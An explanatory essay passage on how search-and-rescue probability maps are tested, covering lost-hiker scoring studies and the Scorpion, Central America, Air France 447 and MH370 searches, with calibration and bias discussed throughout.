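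Rank doesn't measure overconfidence. If the four areas are equally large and the hiker is in the forest, the checking model's map ranks the forest second, so r is 0.375 and R is 0.25. The confident map gets the same score if it also ranks the forest second. This is a serious weakness for checking an agent's probabilities, because the agent may rank the areas correctly and still be far too sure of the first one.

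### Rings and watersheds

The cases for MapScore came from the International Search and Rescue Incident Database, which Robert Koester, a search-and-rescue researcher, and his collaborators began in 2002. His handbook *Lost Person Behavior* (2008) drew on about 50,000 incidents. According to Koester's *LPB2 Updates* (2025), the database held 532,816 incidents by October 2025, including 231,398 from the US Coast Guard. Most of the records available for MapScore lacked usable coordinates for both the starting point of the search and the find.

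Sava, Twardy and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Lost Person Behavior Models*, had 376 cases with both: 199 from Yosemite National Park, 89 from New York and 88 from Arizona. They centred a map 25 kilometres across on each starting point and compared three models:

- **Distance rings.** The model draws the usual circles at 25%, 50% and 75%, plus one at 95%, using the handbook's distances for similar people. It divides each ring's probability by its area, so pixels near the centre get the most.
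- **Watersheds.** A watershed is the land that drains to the same stream, and its edges follow ridges that are tiring to cross. In 398 cases, 54% of people were in the watershed where the search started and another 36% in a neighbouring one.
- **Rings and watersheds combined.** The model treats each overlap of a ring and a watershed distance separately. For example, 61 of 355 people were in the second ring and still in the original watershed, so that combination gets 17% of the probability.

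The average scores were:

| Cases | Rings | Watersheds | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 376 | 0.780 | 0.611 | 0.805 |
| Arizona | 0.632 | 0.533 | 0.656 |
| New York | 0.841 | 0.666 | 0.887 |
| Yosemite | 0.818 | 0.621 | 0.834 |

The combined model's average score was only 0.025 higher than the rings'. In terms of r, searchers using the rings would cover 11% of the map on average before reaching the person, and those using the combined model just under 10%, a saving of about 8 square kilometres out of 625. The 95% confidence intervals for the rings (0.740 to 0.819) and the combined model (0.769 to 0.841) overlap, but both were scored on the same cases, and in a case-by-case comparison a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

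Even so, the combined model's win is less secure than that figure suggests, because its probabilities came from 355 cases that seem to be largely the same ones Sava and colleagues scored it on. The rings, by contrast, came from the 2008 handbook, before the Yosemite records became available. A fair comparison would have built the combined model on some cases and scored it on others.

The same 355 cases allow a test of the rings' calibration, which the rank score can't provide:

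| Circle | Share of finds expected inside | Share of finds inside |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 53% |
| 75% | 75% | 69% |
| 95% | 95% | 91% |

The inner circles fit the past cases well, but the outer ones are too small. The model predicts about 18 people beyond the 95% circle, and there were 33. A checking model built on these circles would therefore mark an agent as mistaken for giving a 9% probability to the land outside the 95% circle, although 9% of the people in these cases were there.

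All of these scores evaluate only the map at the start of a search. A planner needs other evidence to check the estimates used later, such as the background rate for red hats or the probability of detection for a sweep.

Sava and colleagues hoped models would score above 0.9 within a year. But the website closed for lack of use, according to the MapScore page on GitHub, which still offers the cases from the three regions. Rings are still common; for example, *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (2026) builds its starting map from rings and statistics on how far people stray from trails and from their intended direction.

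### Simulated walkers

In *Predictive Probability Density Mapping for Search and Rescue Using An Agent-Based Approach* (2024), Ewers, Anderson and Thomson tried, like Ge and colleagues, to improve on rings by simulating how a lost person walks. They gave each simulated walker one of four goals: paths, buildings, trees or water. They ran 50,000 walks from 270 starting points on the Scottish island of Arran and stopped the walks at times based on how long real lost hikers kept moving.

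The test took the kinds of ground where the model's walkers ended up and compared them with British records of 130 solo hikers, using a divergence that is 0 when two distributions match. The model scored 61.56, and a random distribution scored 159.16. The team's previous version had scored 306.02, which is worse than random, even though its behaviour was plausible.

The test is partly circular, because Ewers and colleagues used the same records to decide how many simulated walkers should head for each kind of ground. Open ground is the exception, since no walker aims for it, yet 38% of the simulated finds were there, close to the 41% in the records. The test doesn't measure distance or direction, so a walker who ends at the wrong farmhouse, far from the real hiker, still counts as a match. The University of Glasgow's *Computer model that ‘thinks’ like a missing person* (2025) suggests that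 the simulated behaviour accurately reflects that of lost people, but such a test can't show that. It also says the model needs further validation before real use.

Hashimoto, Heintzman and colleagues (2022), in *An agent-based model reveals lost person behavior*, used the real find locations of 65 hikers from the incident database. They simulated 462 mixtures of six behaviours for these hikers, then tested an average mixture on each hiker after fitting it to the other 64. In 58.5% of cases, the fitted mixture beat at least 95% of the alternatives.

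This is a better design, since the test case isn't used in the fitting. However, the score uses the point on each simulated walk closest to where the hiker was found, so a walk that passes that spot and continues for miles scores as well as one that ends there. Hashimoto and colleagues also excluded everyone within a kilometre of the starting point, where rings concentrate their probability. They showed that one mixture of behaviours predicts better than most others, but not that it predicts better than rings.

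*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the same 65 hikers. The model received a terrain map marked with the starting point and had to name one spot where the hiker might be. The researchers compared a plain prompt with four that drew attention to landmarks and to how people move. The best of the four reduced the average error by only 11 metres. It helped more in 36 cases where the hiker was near a prominent feature such as a trail junction or a small lake, reducing the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But another language model had selected those cases using maps that showed where the hiker was found, so searchers could not tell during a live search whether theirs was such a case.

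Aharon and colleagues also sized each map so that the find location would fit inside it, which gave the language model a hint that a search manager wouldn't have. The model gave only a single spot, which doesn't show how sure it was. If they had asked for a probability for every cell, they could have compared its calibration with a ring model's on the same cases.

### How many cases a test needs

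Chance alone can make a calibrated map look bad, or a bad one look calibrated. If a region truly has probability p and the planner has n independent cases, the share of finds inside it will fall within this margin of p about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. For a 50% region and 20 cases, the margin is 22 percentage points, so about 28% to 72% of the finds may lie inside the region by chance. The margin is 12 points with the 65 hikers and about 5 with 400 cases.

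The outer edge of a map is especially hard to test. In 20 cases, a planner expects one find outside a correct 95% circle. If the circle holds only 90% of finds, there is still a 39% chance of seeing one or none outside it. The 355 cases above were enough to show the fault in the outer rings, because the margin of error for a 95% circle was 2.3 percentage points and the shortfall was 4.3.

When comparable cases are too rare, researchers may still be able to test a model on ordinary ones. Analysts did this for the missing airliner MH370 by trying their satellite-data model on flights with known paths.

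### Which past cases are similar

The rings depend on whom the planner counts as similar to the missing person. William Syrotuck, who introduced the ring model in the 1970s, put everyone over 65 in one group. Koester and a colleague later separated elderly people in Virginia by whether they had dementia, and found that those with dementia had travelled 0.9 kilometres on average and the others 2.6. Rings based on the combined group would have been too wide for people with dementia and too narrow for the others.

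Koester assigns a person to a group by checking categories in a fixed order: external forces such as an abduction or an aircraft crash, vehicles, cognitive conditions such as dementia, age if the person is a child, and finally activity. A man with dementia who goes missing on a hike therefore counts as a dementia case. When checking an agent, the fixed order keeps the planner from choosing a group after seeing the agent's answer. It doesn't help much when the facts are uncertain. If a hiker's family says he has been forgetful lately, the planner could treat "hiker" and "person with dementia" as two scenarios and weight their maps.

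Narrower groups match the missing person more closely but contain fewer cases. The handbook's hiker table has 568 cases for temperate mountains, 58 for dry flat country and 8 for towns, where it gives only a median distance. When the number of cases for people with dementia in temperate mountains grew from 95 to 1,207, the median rose only from 0.5 to 0.6 miles, but the 95% distance rose from 5.1 to 7.0 miles. An agent that disagreed with the old 95% distance might therefore have been right.

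Only some details justify a separate group. *Updates to LPB + ISRID* (Koester, 2023) lists age as affecting where people are found, but not sex, physical condition or whether they were alone. Region also matters. Search teams in Colorado and New Mexico told Koester that his Virginia statistics often didn't match their searches.

Statistics from all past cases mostly describe easy finds, because more than 90% of searches end within a few hours, after teams check the obvious places. By the time anyone needs a detailed map, those checks have usually failed. The planner should enter them as empty sweeps before comparing the map with an agent's, or the map will put too much probability near the starting point.

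### People nobody found

A person who is never found has no find location, so no score can include that case. The rules in dbS Productions' *International Search & Rescue Incident Database*, a chapter of Koester's handbook, exclude any record that lacks the data for a necessary statistic, as well as cases that only the police handled and reports from the lost people themselves. Many people who find their own way out never enter the records. Leaving them out does little harm, since a planner needs to know about people who require a search, but unsolved searches are cases in which a map may have failed.

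Koester reports that searchers found no trace of 2.4% of people who went missing alone, compared with 0.7% of those in groups. Suppose that 95% of the lone people who were found lay within some circle, and that all of the missing 2.4% were outside it. The circle would then have held only 92.7% of all the lone people, leaving 7.3% outside instead of 5%. A 50% circle would drop only to 48.8%, so the missing cases could affect the edge of the map much more than its centre. The true bias is probably smaller, because some of these people may lie close to the starting point, under water or in dense undergrowth.

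The records of solved cases may have a related bias, since searchers can find people only where they look. If teams search mostly inside the rings, they will miss more of the people outside, and the next set of statistics will make the rings seem more accurate than they are.

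## Searches that ended in a find: Scorpion, Central America and Air France 447

Deep-sea wrecks are too few and too varied for anyone to score search models on them the way MapScore scored maps of lost hikers. Advocates of Bayesian search theory instead point to three famous finds: the submarine Scorpion in 1968, the gold ship Central America in 1988 and Air France Flight 447 in 2011. Searchers had a probability map each time. These finds are good evidence for the maps only if the analysts finished the maps beforehand and the searchers would have done worse without them.

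### Scorpion

Scorpion, a US nuclear submarine, disappeared in May 1968 on its way home across the Atlantic with 99 men aboard. *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft* (Keller, 2015) describes an initial area of uncertainty about 2,500 nautical miles long and a final search area of 12 by 10. Much of this reduction came from sound recordings. About a day after the submarine's last message, underwater listening systems picked up an explosion followed by crushing noises. According to an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy combined these recordings with Scorpion's presumed track and speed, and chose an area some 400 miles southwest of the Azores.

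Richardson and Stone (1971) describe the probability map in *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion*. Other people had proposed nine scenarios for the loss and weighted each by its credibility. The analysts simulated each scenario many times and combined the results into a prior map before the wreck was found. The wreck lay within 260 yards of the cell with the highest prior probability.

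The map also seems to have added information beyond the recordings. Suppose the recordings alone had narrowed the search to the final 120 square nautical miles, and each cell was a nautical mile across. A cell picked at random would then come within 260 yards of the wreck less than 2% of the time. But a distance in yards, like MapScore's ranks, doesn't show whether the map was overconfident.

The find also didn't settle what had happened to the submarine. John Craven, the Navy scientist behind the scenarios, favoured one in which a torpedo started up on board and the crew turned the submarine around to disarm it. According to an article in the Naval Submarine League's archive, a torpedo warhead exploded while the crew was trying to load the torpedo into a tube and get rid of it. *Why the Scorpion Was Lost* (2018), published by IUSSCAA, an association of veterans of the Navy's listening network,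 draws on a 1970 report about damaged battery parts from the wreck and discusses battery explosions during charging.

A map can be right about the place even if the explanation behind it is wrong, because several explanations may fit the same place. If searchers find the hiker at the shore, the probability that he left his route to visit the lake rises from 0.20 to 0.56, which leaves a 0.44 probability that he got there some other way. A find is therefore a much better test of an agent's probabilities for places than of its explanation for them.

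### Central America

The steamer Central America sank in a hurricane in September 1857 with a cargo of Californian gold. About 425 people died. No instrument recorded where it went down, so the evidence was mostly testimony, including conflicting positions reported by the captains of several ships.

*Search for the SS Central America* (Stone, 1992) recounts that in 1985 a group of treasure hunters led by Tommy Thompson asked Lawrence Stone to make a probability map. Stone used weighted scenarios, as in the Scorpion search, which suit conflicting testimony much better than averaging does. Suppose two captains reported positions 30 miles apart, each with a typical error of 5 miles. The average is a point 15 miles from both, where the wreck is unlikely to be if one captain is right. On a map that gives each captain half the weight, the probability density at that point is only about 2% of the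 density at either reported position.

The map existed about three years before the find, so it wasn't drawn to fit the wreck's location. It is harder to tell how much the map helped. Kinder, who wrote a history of the hunt, describes Thompson looking in late 1984 for a ship suited to a sonar search in deep water two hundred miles off the coast. Thompson therefore knew roughly where to look before he hired Stone, and the map could mainly help him decide which parts of that region to search first.

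Thompson was also very persistent. By September 1988, according to Outside's *Billion Dollar Boat*, the group had spent more than $4.5 million and nearly six months at sea over two earlier seasons, and he was still far from sure that he was any closer to the gold. A long enough sonar search would probably have found the ship even with a mediocre map. A good map saves time, but to measure how much, we would have to know how long the search would have taken without it. Stone himself criticised the analysis in Stone (2010), using information that had come to light since 1992.

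### Air France 447: four searches that found nothing

Air France Flight 447 disappeared in a storm on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. It had sent its position by satellite every ten minutes, and all its automatic messages stopped about four minutes after the last position report. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, concluded that it must have hit the sea within 40 nautical miles of that position, a circle of about 17,000 square kilometres.

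*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes four searches that failed before the successful one. The last column of the table shows the chance that the underwater searches up to that point would have found the wreck, as calculated in *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2019).

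| Search | Dates | Assumed probability of detection in the area covered | Chance of a find so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships looking for debris | 1–6 June 2009 | Varied from place to place | – |
| Hydrophones listening for beacons | June–July 2009 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Sonar south of the last position | August 2009 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Sonar, mainly north and west of the last position | April–May 2010 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

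Each of the aircraft's two flight recorders carried a beacon that was supposed to send a sound signal once it touched water. The beacons' batteries would last 30 to 40 days. Two tugs towed hydrophones back and forth above the sea floor, and a French nuclear submarine also listened, but nobody heard a beacon.

In May 2010 the French Navy reported that it had found two beacon-like signals in the submarine's recordings from the previous year. A faint signal in a noisy recording is weak evidence, but the BEA interrupted its sonar search to spend six days checking the area the signals seemed to come from. According to BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), it found nothing there, and the wreck was later discovered 40 nautical miles away.

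A group of oceanographers had chosen the main area for the 2010 search. They used models of currents and wind to work out where the bodies and debris that ships recovered from 6 June onwards had drifted from. They calculated a 95% probability that the wreck was inside a rectangle of about 3,000 square kilometres, but it was outside.

Ollitrault, Bentamy and colleagues explain in *Search of the AF447 wreckage area* that the group knew very little about the currents near the crash because the nearest drifting buoys were at least 100 kilometres away during the first two days. They estimated the position error after five days at about 25 kilometres for their best reconstruction from buoy data, and at 35 to 100 kilometres for the ocean models. A rectangle of that size can hold 95% of a bell-shaped distribution only if the overall error is about 17 kilometres, which is smaller than any of these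 estimates.

The group had averaged the results of several models, which makes an estimate more precise if the models' errors are independent. These models all lacked data from the same place on the same two days, so their errors were probably related. This seems to be why the rectangle was too small. An agent makes much the same mistake when it counts two photographs of one hat as separate clues and becomes too confident.

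### The map that combined the failures

In July 2010 the BEA asked Metron, the company where Stone and Keller worked, to combine all the evidence in one map. The analysts started with three maps of where the aircraft might have hit the water:

- **Flight range, 35%.** The crash was equally likely to have happened anywhere in the circle.
- **Earlier accidents, 35%.** In nine accidents in which crews lost control at cruising altitude, every aircraft came down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. The analysts represented this with a bell-shaped distribution around the last known position, with a standard deviation of 8 nautical miles.
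- **Drift, 30%.** The analysts traced the recovered bodies back to the time of the crash, with random variation in the winds and currents. The possible crash sites spread far beyond the circle, so they trusted this map least and cut it off at the edge.

Stone and colleagues later thought they should have multiplied by the drift map instead of adding it as a scenario. By adding it, they treated it as an alternative to the accident data, although both could be informative at once. The positions of the bodies are evidence about the crash whichever account of the flight is true, just as the hat is evidence about the hiker.

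Next they updated the map for each failed search. The search from the air posed a problem, because on their assumptions it should have found something sooner than the sixth day. They took this as a sign that the assumptions might be wrong. They put a probability of 0.7 on the search having been ineffective for some unknown reason, and calculated the chance of a miss at each location as

chance of a miss = 0.7 + 0.3 × q

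where q is the chance of a miss if the search worked as expected. Even where q was close to zero, the failure could take away no more than 30% of a location's weight before the analysts rescaled the map. The 0.7 works like a reserve hypothesis for a single search. It is a guess, but it stopped a doubtful calculation from almost ruling out parts of the ocean.

### How much a silent beacon proves

The analysts put the chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres to the side of the hydrophone's path at 0.9. Data from earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was:

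- both working: 0.8² × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.634
- one working: 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.288
- total: 0.92

But the beacons might have been so close together that any impact that destroyed one would destroy the other, in which case the chance was only 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The analysts gave this case a weight of 0.75 and the independent case 0.25, giving a weighted average of 0.77. The same figures imply a probability of 0.16 that neither beacon worked.

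The searchers eventually found the wreck 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position, in an area the hydrophones had already covered. The BEA's reconstruction shows that two passes, on 22 and 23 June 2009, came close enough for an operator to have heard a working beacon.

A simplified version of the prior leaves out the drift map and gives the other two equal weight. In this version, before any search, a square mile at the wreck site is about ten times as likely to contain the wreck as a square mile near the edge of the circle. The table shows how that ratio changes if the hydrophones pass over the site and detect nothing, while nobody searches the edge.

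| Assumption about the beacons | Chance of silence if the wreck is there | Wreck site compared with the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Both failed | 1 | 10 times as likely |
| Analysts' estimate, one pass | 0.23 | 2.3 times |
| Analysts' estimate, two passes | 0.17 | 1.7 times |
| Certain to work, one pass | 0.10 | equal |
| Analysts' estimate, two passes treated as independent | 0.05 | half |
| Certain to work, two passes | 0.01 | one tenth |

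A planner who is sure the beacons work and counts both passes would search the edge of the circle long before the place where the aircraft is. A checking model built on that assumption would rate an agent as badly wrong for keeping a high probability near the centre, although the agent would be right.

The two rows for the analysts' estimate with two passes differ because a beacon that is broken on the first pass is still broken on the second. The second pass gives the operator another chance to hear a working beacon, but doesn't help detect a broken one. Stone and colleagues write that they multiplied a location's weight by 0.23 for each path that came close enough. If they counted the two passes as separate paths, they cut the weight of the wreck site about three times as much as their own estimate of beacon failure justified.

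The planner in the hiker search could make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a setup error stops the drones' detection software from detecting anyone. Two empty sweeps of the trail then lower the probability that the hiker is there from 0.40 to 0.083, compared with 0.026 if the planner is certain the software works. More sweeps with the same software can never bring it below 0.0625. To rule out the trail, the planner has to test the software or send a person to look.

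### Two maps

Because of doubts about the beacons, Stone and colleagues made a second map that assumed both had failed and left out the hydrophone search. On this assumption, all the underwater searching so far had a 29% chance of finding the wreck, half the 58% on the main map. Keller reports that the BEA chose this second map. The wreck lay in one of the map's high-probability areas.

Stone and colleagues later wrote that it would have been better to calculate a joint distribution for the wreck's location and the beacons' state. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, adds that this would have given the BEA a probability that the beacons had failed. Using the analysts' figures, if the wreck was at the site and one pass detected nothing, that probability rises from 0.16 to about 0.70, then to about 0.96 after a second pass with no detection.

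A joint distribution would have changed the location map less than the beacons-failed map did. Averaging over working and failed beacons gives exactly the chance of 0.23 that the analysts had already used for a single pass, so the result would have differed from the main map only where several passes overlapped. The beacons-failed map raised the probability of failure from 0.16 to 1. Stone and colleagues had reasons to doubt the 0.16, but they could have chosen a higher figure and kept a single map.

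Investigators later recovered one of the beacons, still attached to its recorder, but never found the other. The recovered beacon did not transmit properly even with a fresh battery. Stone and colleagues took this as a sign that the crash had damaged the beacons. The BEA called the test inconclusive because nobody could tell what state the beacons had been in two years earlier. The best evidence that the beacons failed is still that the hydrophones passed close to them and the operators heard nothing.

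### Whether the map found the aircraft

The forecast was public before the find. The BEA put the Metron report on its website on 20 January 2011. On 4 February, Hyperveloce (2011), a user of a pilots' forum, discussed the report's maps in *Metron report* and questioned the use of only nine accidents. The new search began on 25 March, and on 2 April the team saw the debris field in sonar data from an underwater vehicle. Photographs confirmed it the next day.

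But the report contained two maps, and publishing two forecasts raises the chance that one of them is right. The BEA chose the beacons-failed map before the search, which partly answers this objection. A fair score would still have to cover both maps, using weights set in advance, and the analysts had set none.

The searchers may not have needed the map. The BEA says that the Metron study "reinforced" its own review of the earlier searches. It planned to start at the centre of the circle and work systematically, leaving out the areas that sonar had already covered. Ollitrault and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In November 2010, after the search of their rectangle failed, they proposed searching within 20 nautical miles of the last known position.

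Searching outwards in rings from the last known position would also have worked. This simple rule is hard to beat in searches for lost hikers too. The area within 6.5 nautical miles of the last known position is about 455 square kilometres, less than 3% of the circle, so a sonar team following the rule would have reached the wreck after covering a fraction of the 6,300 square kilometres searched in 2010.

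The searchers didn't go to the area where the wreck lay sooner partly because hydrophones had already covered it without detecting the aircraft's beacons. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, argues that they would not have found the wreck if they had trusted that result and built it into the prior, so the credit belongs to the people who used the method well. Welsh also points out that a Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties that someone decides to include. Both points seem right, but the method did make the analysts write down a probability that the beacons had survived, which they and others could then question. A planner who just marks the area "searched" assumes that the beacons were working without stating it.

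Stone and colleagues claim that failing to use a Bayesian approach in 2010 delayed the find by up to a year. The ratios in the table partly support this claim. With the analysts' estimate for the beacons, the wreck site was still a better place to look than the unsearched edge. The accident data were also available in time, since the Russian investigators who had helped analyse them gave a briefing in October 2009. But Bayes' rule alone wouldn't have been enough. If the planners had trusted the beacons completely, or treated the two silent passes as independent, applying the rule correctly would have led them to search away from the wreck.

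Metron's earlier role complicates the claim. The BEA first consulted the company in July 2009 and saw its analysis while planning that summer's sonar search, which found nothing. The BEA chose the area itself because it was flat enough for towed sonar and nobody had searched it, so the failure isn't strong evidence against the 2009 analysis. But it does show that having a Bayesian analysis did not guarantee a quick find.

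### Success stories are not a sample

Three finds are weak evidence that the maps helped, because people choose which searches to write about after they know the outcome. If analysts made useless maps for thirty searches and one search in ten succeeded anyway, they would still have three finds to describe. Calculating the success rate requires counting the failures, which lists of famous finds leave out.

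The Air France paper appeared in what Welsh describes as a collection of highly successful applications of statistics. Keller lists Scorpion, Central America and Air France 447 as the searches in Metron's background. The list leaves out the search for Steve Fossett, an adventurer whose plane disappeared in 2007, though Stone and colleagues mention it. The break in that case came a year later, when a hiker found Fossett's identity cards by chance.

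Searches that find nothing tend to leave shorter accounts. Saade's *Search Survey for S/V Tenacious* reports that in 2007 a survey company scanned about 1,000 square kilometres of sea floor off San Francisco for the computer scientist Jim Gray's yacht. The company gave up at the end of May without finding him. The case shows that good equipment and months of work can produce nothing, whether or not anyone used a probability map, but few people would cite it as a lesson in search theory.

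A list of successful Bayesian searches can include finds that owe little to the mathematics. In 1966 a hydrogen bomb fell into the sea off Palomares, Spain, after a US bomber broke up. A local fisherman saw a parachute carry something heavy into the water, and the crew of the submersible Alvin found the bomb close to where he said it had gone in. Popular accounts often credit Bayesian search with the find, but the searchers had his report to tell them where to start.

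The same finds can also be credited to the search equipment. Brundage (1988), in *NRL's Deep Sea Floor Search ERA*, covers the Scorpion and the hydrogen bomb in a history of the equipment on the Navy ship Mizar and its major achievements. A historian of sonar or underwater vehicles could likewise credit that technology with finding Air France 447. Each find required a place to look, equipment that worked there and continued funding, so no single find can show how much the probability map contributed.

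The selection may also make the maps look worse than they are. People usually call in specialists after simpler searches have failed, so a low success rate wouldn't show that the specialists' maps were bad. A better test would take every search for which planners had made a map and compare its length with the time a simple rule, such as working outwards from the last known position, would have taken. The Coast Guard is in a good position to do this because its records include failed searches and, as Stone points out, its officers plan searches with SAROPS every day.

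Keller used the three finds to argue for using the same methods to search for Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370, which had disappeared the year before her talk.

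## Flight MH370: a tested model and no wreck

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing early on 8 March 2014 with 239 people aboard. The crew's last radio message came at 1:19 am Malaysian time, and two minutes later the aircraft disappeared from air traffic controllers' screens. Military radar tracked it back across Malaysia and up the Strait of Malacca until 2:22. After that, the only record of the flight was a few exchanges with a communications satellite, the last of them at 8:19.

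Analysts turned those exchanges into a probability map and tested their method on flights with known routes. Searchers have since scanned well over 120,000 square kilometres of sea floor without finding the wreck. Nobody yet knows why a model that passed its tests led to an unsuccessful search.

### From satellite signals to a map

Davey, Gordon and colleagues built the model at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and describe it in *Bayesian Methods in the Search for MH370* (2016). The satellite messages contained no positions, but the ground station had logged the arrival time and radio frequency of each one, a practice that began after the loss of Air France 447.

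A signal takes longer to arrive when the aircraft is further from the satellite, so each arrival time places the aircraft on a circle on the earth's surface. On earlier flights of the same aircraft, the typical timing error for the most common kind of message was 29 microseconds. Because the timing covers a round trip, this is a little over 4 kilometres of distance between satellite and aircraft. At 8:19 the aircraft was very close to the relevant part of the last circle, which investigators call the seventh arc.

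The frequency gives a weaker clue. Motion shifts a signal's frequency, and the aircraft's equipment corrected for this as if the satellite stood still and the aircraft were flying level. The satellite was moving slightly, so the correction left an error that depended on the aircraft's speed and direction. A single reading leaves the speed uncertain by about 50 knots and the direction by about 40 degrees.

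Two of the frequency readings still settled whether the aircraft went north or south. The timing data allowed routes north towards Asia as well as routes south. At 2:28 the frequency fitted the north-westerly course that the radar had shown. At 2:39, when someone on the ground tried to phone the aircraft, the frequency fitted only southerly courses, and the values predicted for northerly ones were more than ten standard deviations away. The aircraft must have turned south within those 11 minutes. A checker could point out that an agent still favouring a northern route was contradicting a measurement, without waiting for the wreck to be found.

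The messages were mostly an hour apart, so the analysts also needed a prior over what the aircraft could have done in between. In their model, it cruises under one of five autopilot modes and occasionally turns, changes speed or changes altitude. If the average time between turns is τ hours, then:

chance of no turn in T hours = exp(−T ÷ τ)

If an aircraft averages one hour between turns, its chance of flying for six hours without turning is 0.25%, compared with 55% if it averages ten hours. Davey and colleagues didn't know what average would suit such a strange flight, so they allowed anything from six minutes to ten hours and put half of the probability below one hour. After they updated on the satellite data, 97% of the probability was above one hour. The aircraft seems to have made few turns, if any, once it was heading south.

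The map came from a particle filter, which moves and reweights particles much as SAROPS does. The computer starts each particle near the aircraft's radar position at 2:01, draws random manoeuvres for it, and updates its weight at every satellite message. Few random paths fit all the messages, so the computer splits each promising path into several copies and drops most of the very unlikely paths.

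The position along the arc depends heavily on speed. The analysts allowed speeds between 73% and 84% of the speed of sound, a range based on expert advice about how far the aircraft could fly on its fuel. Slower paths end further north and faster ones further south.

The map also had to account for the descent. Accident investigators thought that the aircraft had run out of fuel shortly before 8:19 and that the last message came from equipment restarting on auxiliary power. In flight simulators, uncontrolled descents mostly ended within 15 nautical miles of where they began. The analysts therefore spread each particle's probability evenly over a disc of that radius, tapering off beyond it. A pilot could have glided the aircraft about 100 nautical miles.

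Davey and colleagues tried many changes to the model, but only changes to the range of speeds and the descent made a significant difference to the map. Those two parts of the model rested largely on expert judgment.

### Sixty tests on six flights

The analysts tested the model on six flights lasting about three to eight hours. Four were earlier flights of the same aircraft, and the other two were in the air at the same time as MH370. For each flight they picked ten sets of messages, roughly an hour apart, to imitate the sparse data from MH370. They compared the resulting maps with each flight's recorded positions.

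In all 60 tests, the aircraft was inside the smallest region containing 85% of the map's probability. A calibrated model would be expected to produce this result in about 51 tests, so Davey and colleagues concluded that their maps were slightly too spread out. This was intentional, because they had assumed larger measurement errors than they observed and allowed more extreme manoeuvres than airline pilots normally make.

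But Davey and colleagues acknowledge that ten tests on one flight share the same route and much of the same error. If the 60 tests were independent, a calibrated model would pass them all less than once in 10,000 tries. If each flight counts as only one test, a calibrated model would pass all six 38% of the time. A model whose 85% regions held the aircraft only 75% of the time would pass all six 18% of the time. The tests rule out a badly broken model, but they are weak evidence that the maps were cautious.

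A bigger problem is that the six flights were ordinary. Their pilots were following flight plans to a known airport, whereas whoever or whatever controlled MH370 had already turned it around and flown it back across Malaysia. Success on routine flights shows that the analysts understood the satellite system and normal cruising, but it is weak evidence about how an aircraft behaves when something has gone badly wrong. The analysts also cut the take-offs and landings out of the test flights, so these tests didn't cover the descent model, one of the two parts that mattered most.

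One experiment did use the strange part of the accident flight. Davey and colleagues started the model about an hour earlier, before the aircraft turned back, and left out the radar data. The final map stayed in the same broad region, but it included a cluster of paths that went much too far north before turning, which the radar data contradicted. The experiment therefore supports the map more than the reconstructed flight.

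### Twelve years of searching

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) ran the first underwater search on behalf of Australia, Malaysia and China. The search began in October 2014 with a target of 60,000 square kilometres, which the three governments doubled in April 2015. Late that year, after further analysis by the defence group, the ships began to concentrate on the area within 40 nautical miles of the arc between 36°S and 39.3°S.

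The governments suspended the search on 17 January 2017. By then, according to the ATSB, the ships had covered more than 120,000 square kilometres with high-resolution sonar. Analysts had marked 661 places of interest in the images. Crews had inspected the 82 most promising and found four shipwrecks.

Experts had met in Canberra in November 2016 to review the evidence while that search was finishing. Their report, ATSB's *MH370* (2016), moved the favoured area north, to about 25,000 square kilometres between 33°S and 36°S, partly because the search had been empty. The analysts had started by giving the five autopilot modes equal probability, and the satellite data favoured two of them, whose paths mostly end in the south. When ships found nothing there, the update shifted probability to the other three modes. The probabilities of the hiker's scenarios changed in the same way after the empty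 sweep of the trail.

The other reason was debris. On 29 July 2015, 508 days after the crash, a flaperon, which is part of a wing, turned up on Réunion, an island near Madagascar. Davey and colleagues used 30 years of data from drifting buoys to estimate how likely an object from each part of the map was to reach Réunion in that time. Multiplying the map by these likelihoods shifted the probability only very slightly north, because after so long at sea an object could have come from almost anywhere in the search area.

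By the time of the review, people had found more than 20 pieces that were definitely or probably from the aircraft. Oceanographers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, simulated the drift of debris from points along the arc and concluded that a crash near 35°S fitted best. They relied partly on the absence of debris. The surface search of March and April 2014 had found none, which counted against crash sites between 32°S and 25°S, and none had turned up in Australia, which counted against sites south of 39°S.

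Missing debris is evidence in the same sense as an empty sweep, but its weight depends on how many pieces were afloat and how likely people were to spot and report them. Davey and colleagues had left missing debris out of their calculation because they couldn't estimate those numbers reliably. The CSIRO argument is sensible, but its strength, like the weight of the hat, is closer to a judgment than a measurement.

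The review concluded that once the new area had been searched, the existing analysis would offer no other promising places to look. *New MH370 search area not specific enough, says Minister* (Creedy, 2016) reports that Australia's transport minister was unconvinced. The governments ended the search the following month without searching the new area.

Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, ran its own search in 2018 and also found nothing. In 2025 Malaysia approved another search by the company, at a new site of 15,000 square kilometres. Ocean Infinity gets $70 million only if it finds wreckage. One phase began in December 2025 and ended on 23 January 2026 without finding any, according to the transport ministry's statement in AFP's *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery* (2026). In June, the transport minister said that 7,428.54 square kilometres remained, so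 the company had searched only about half the site. AFP gives the area covered as about 15,000 square kilometres, but that seems to be the size of the whole site.

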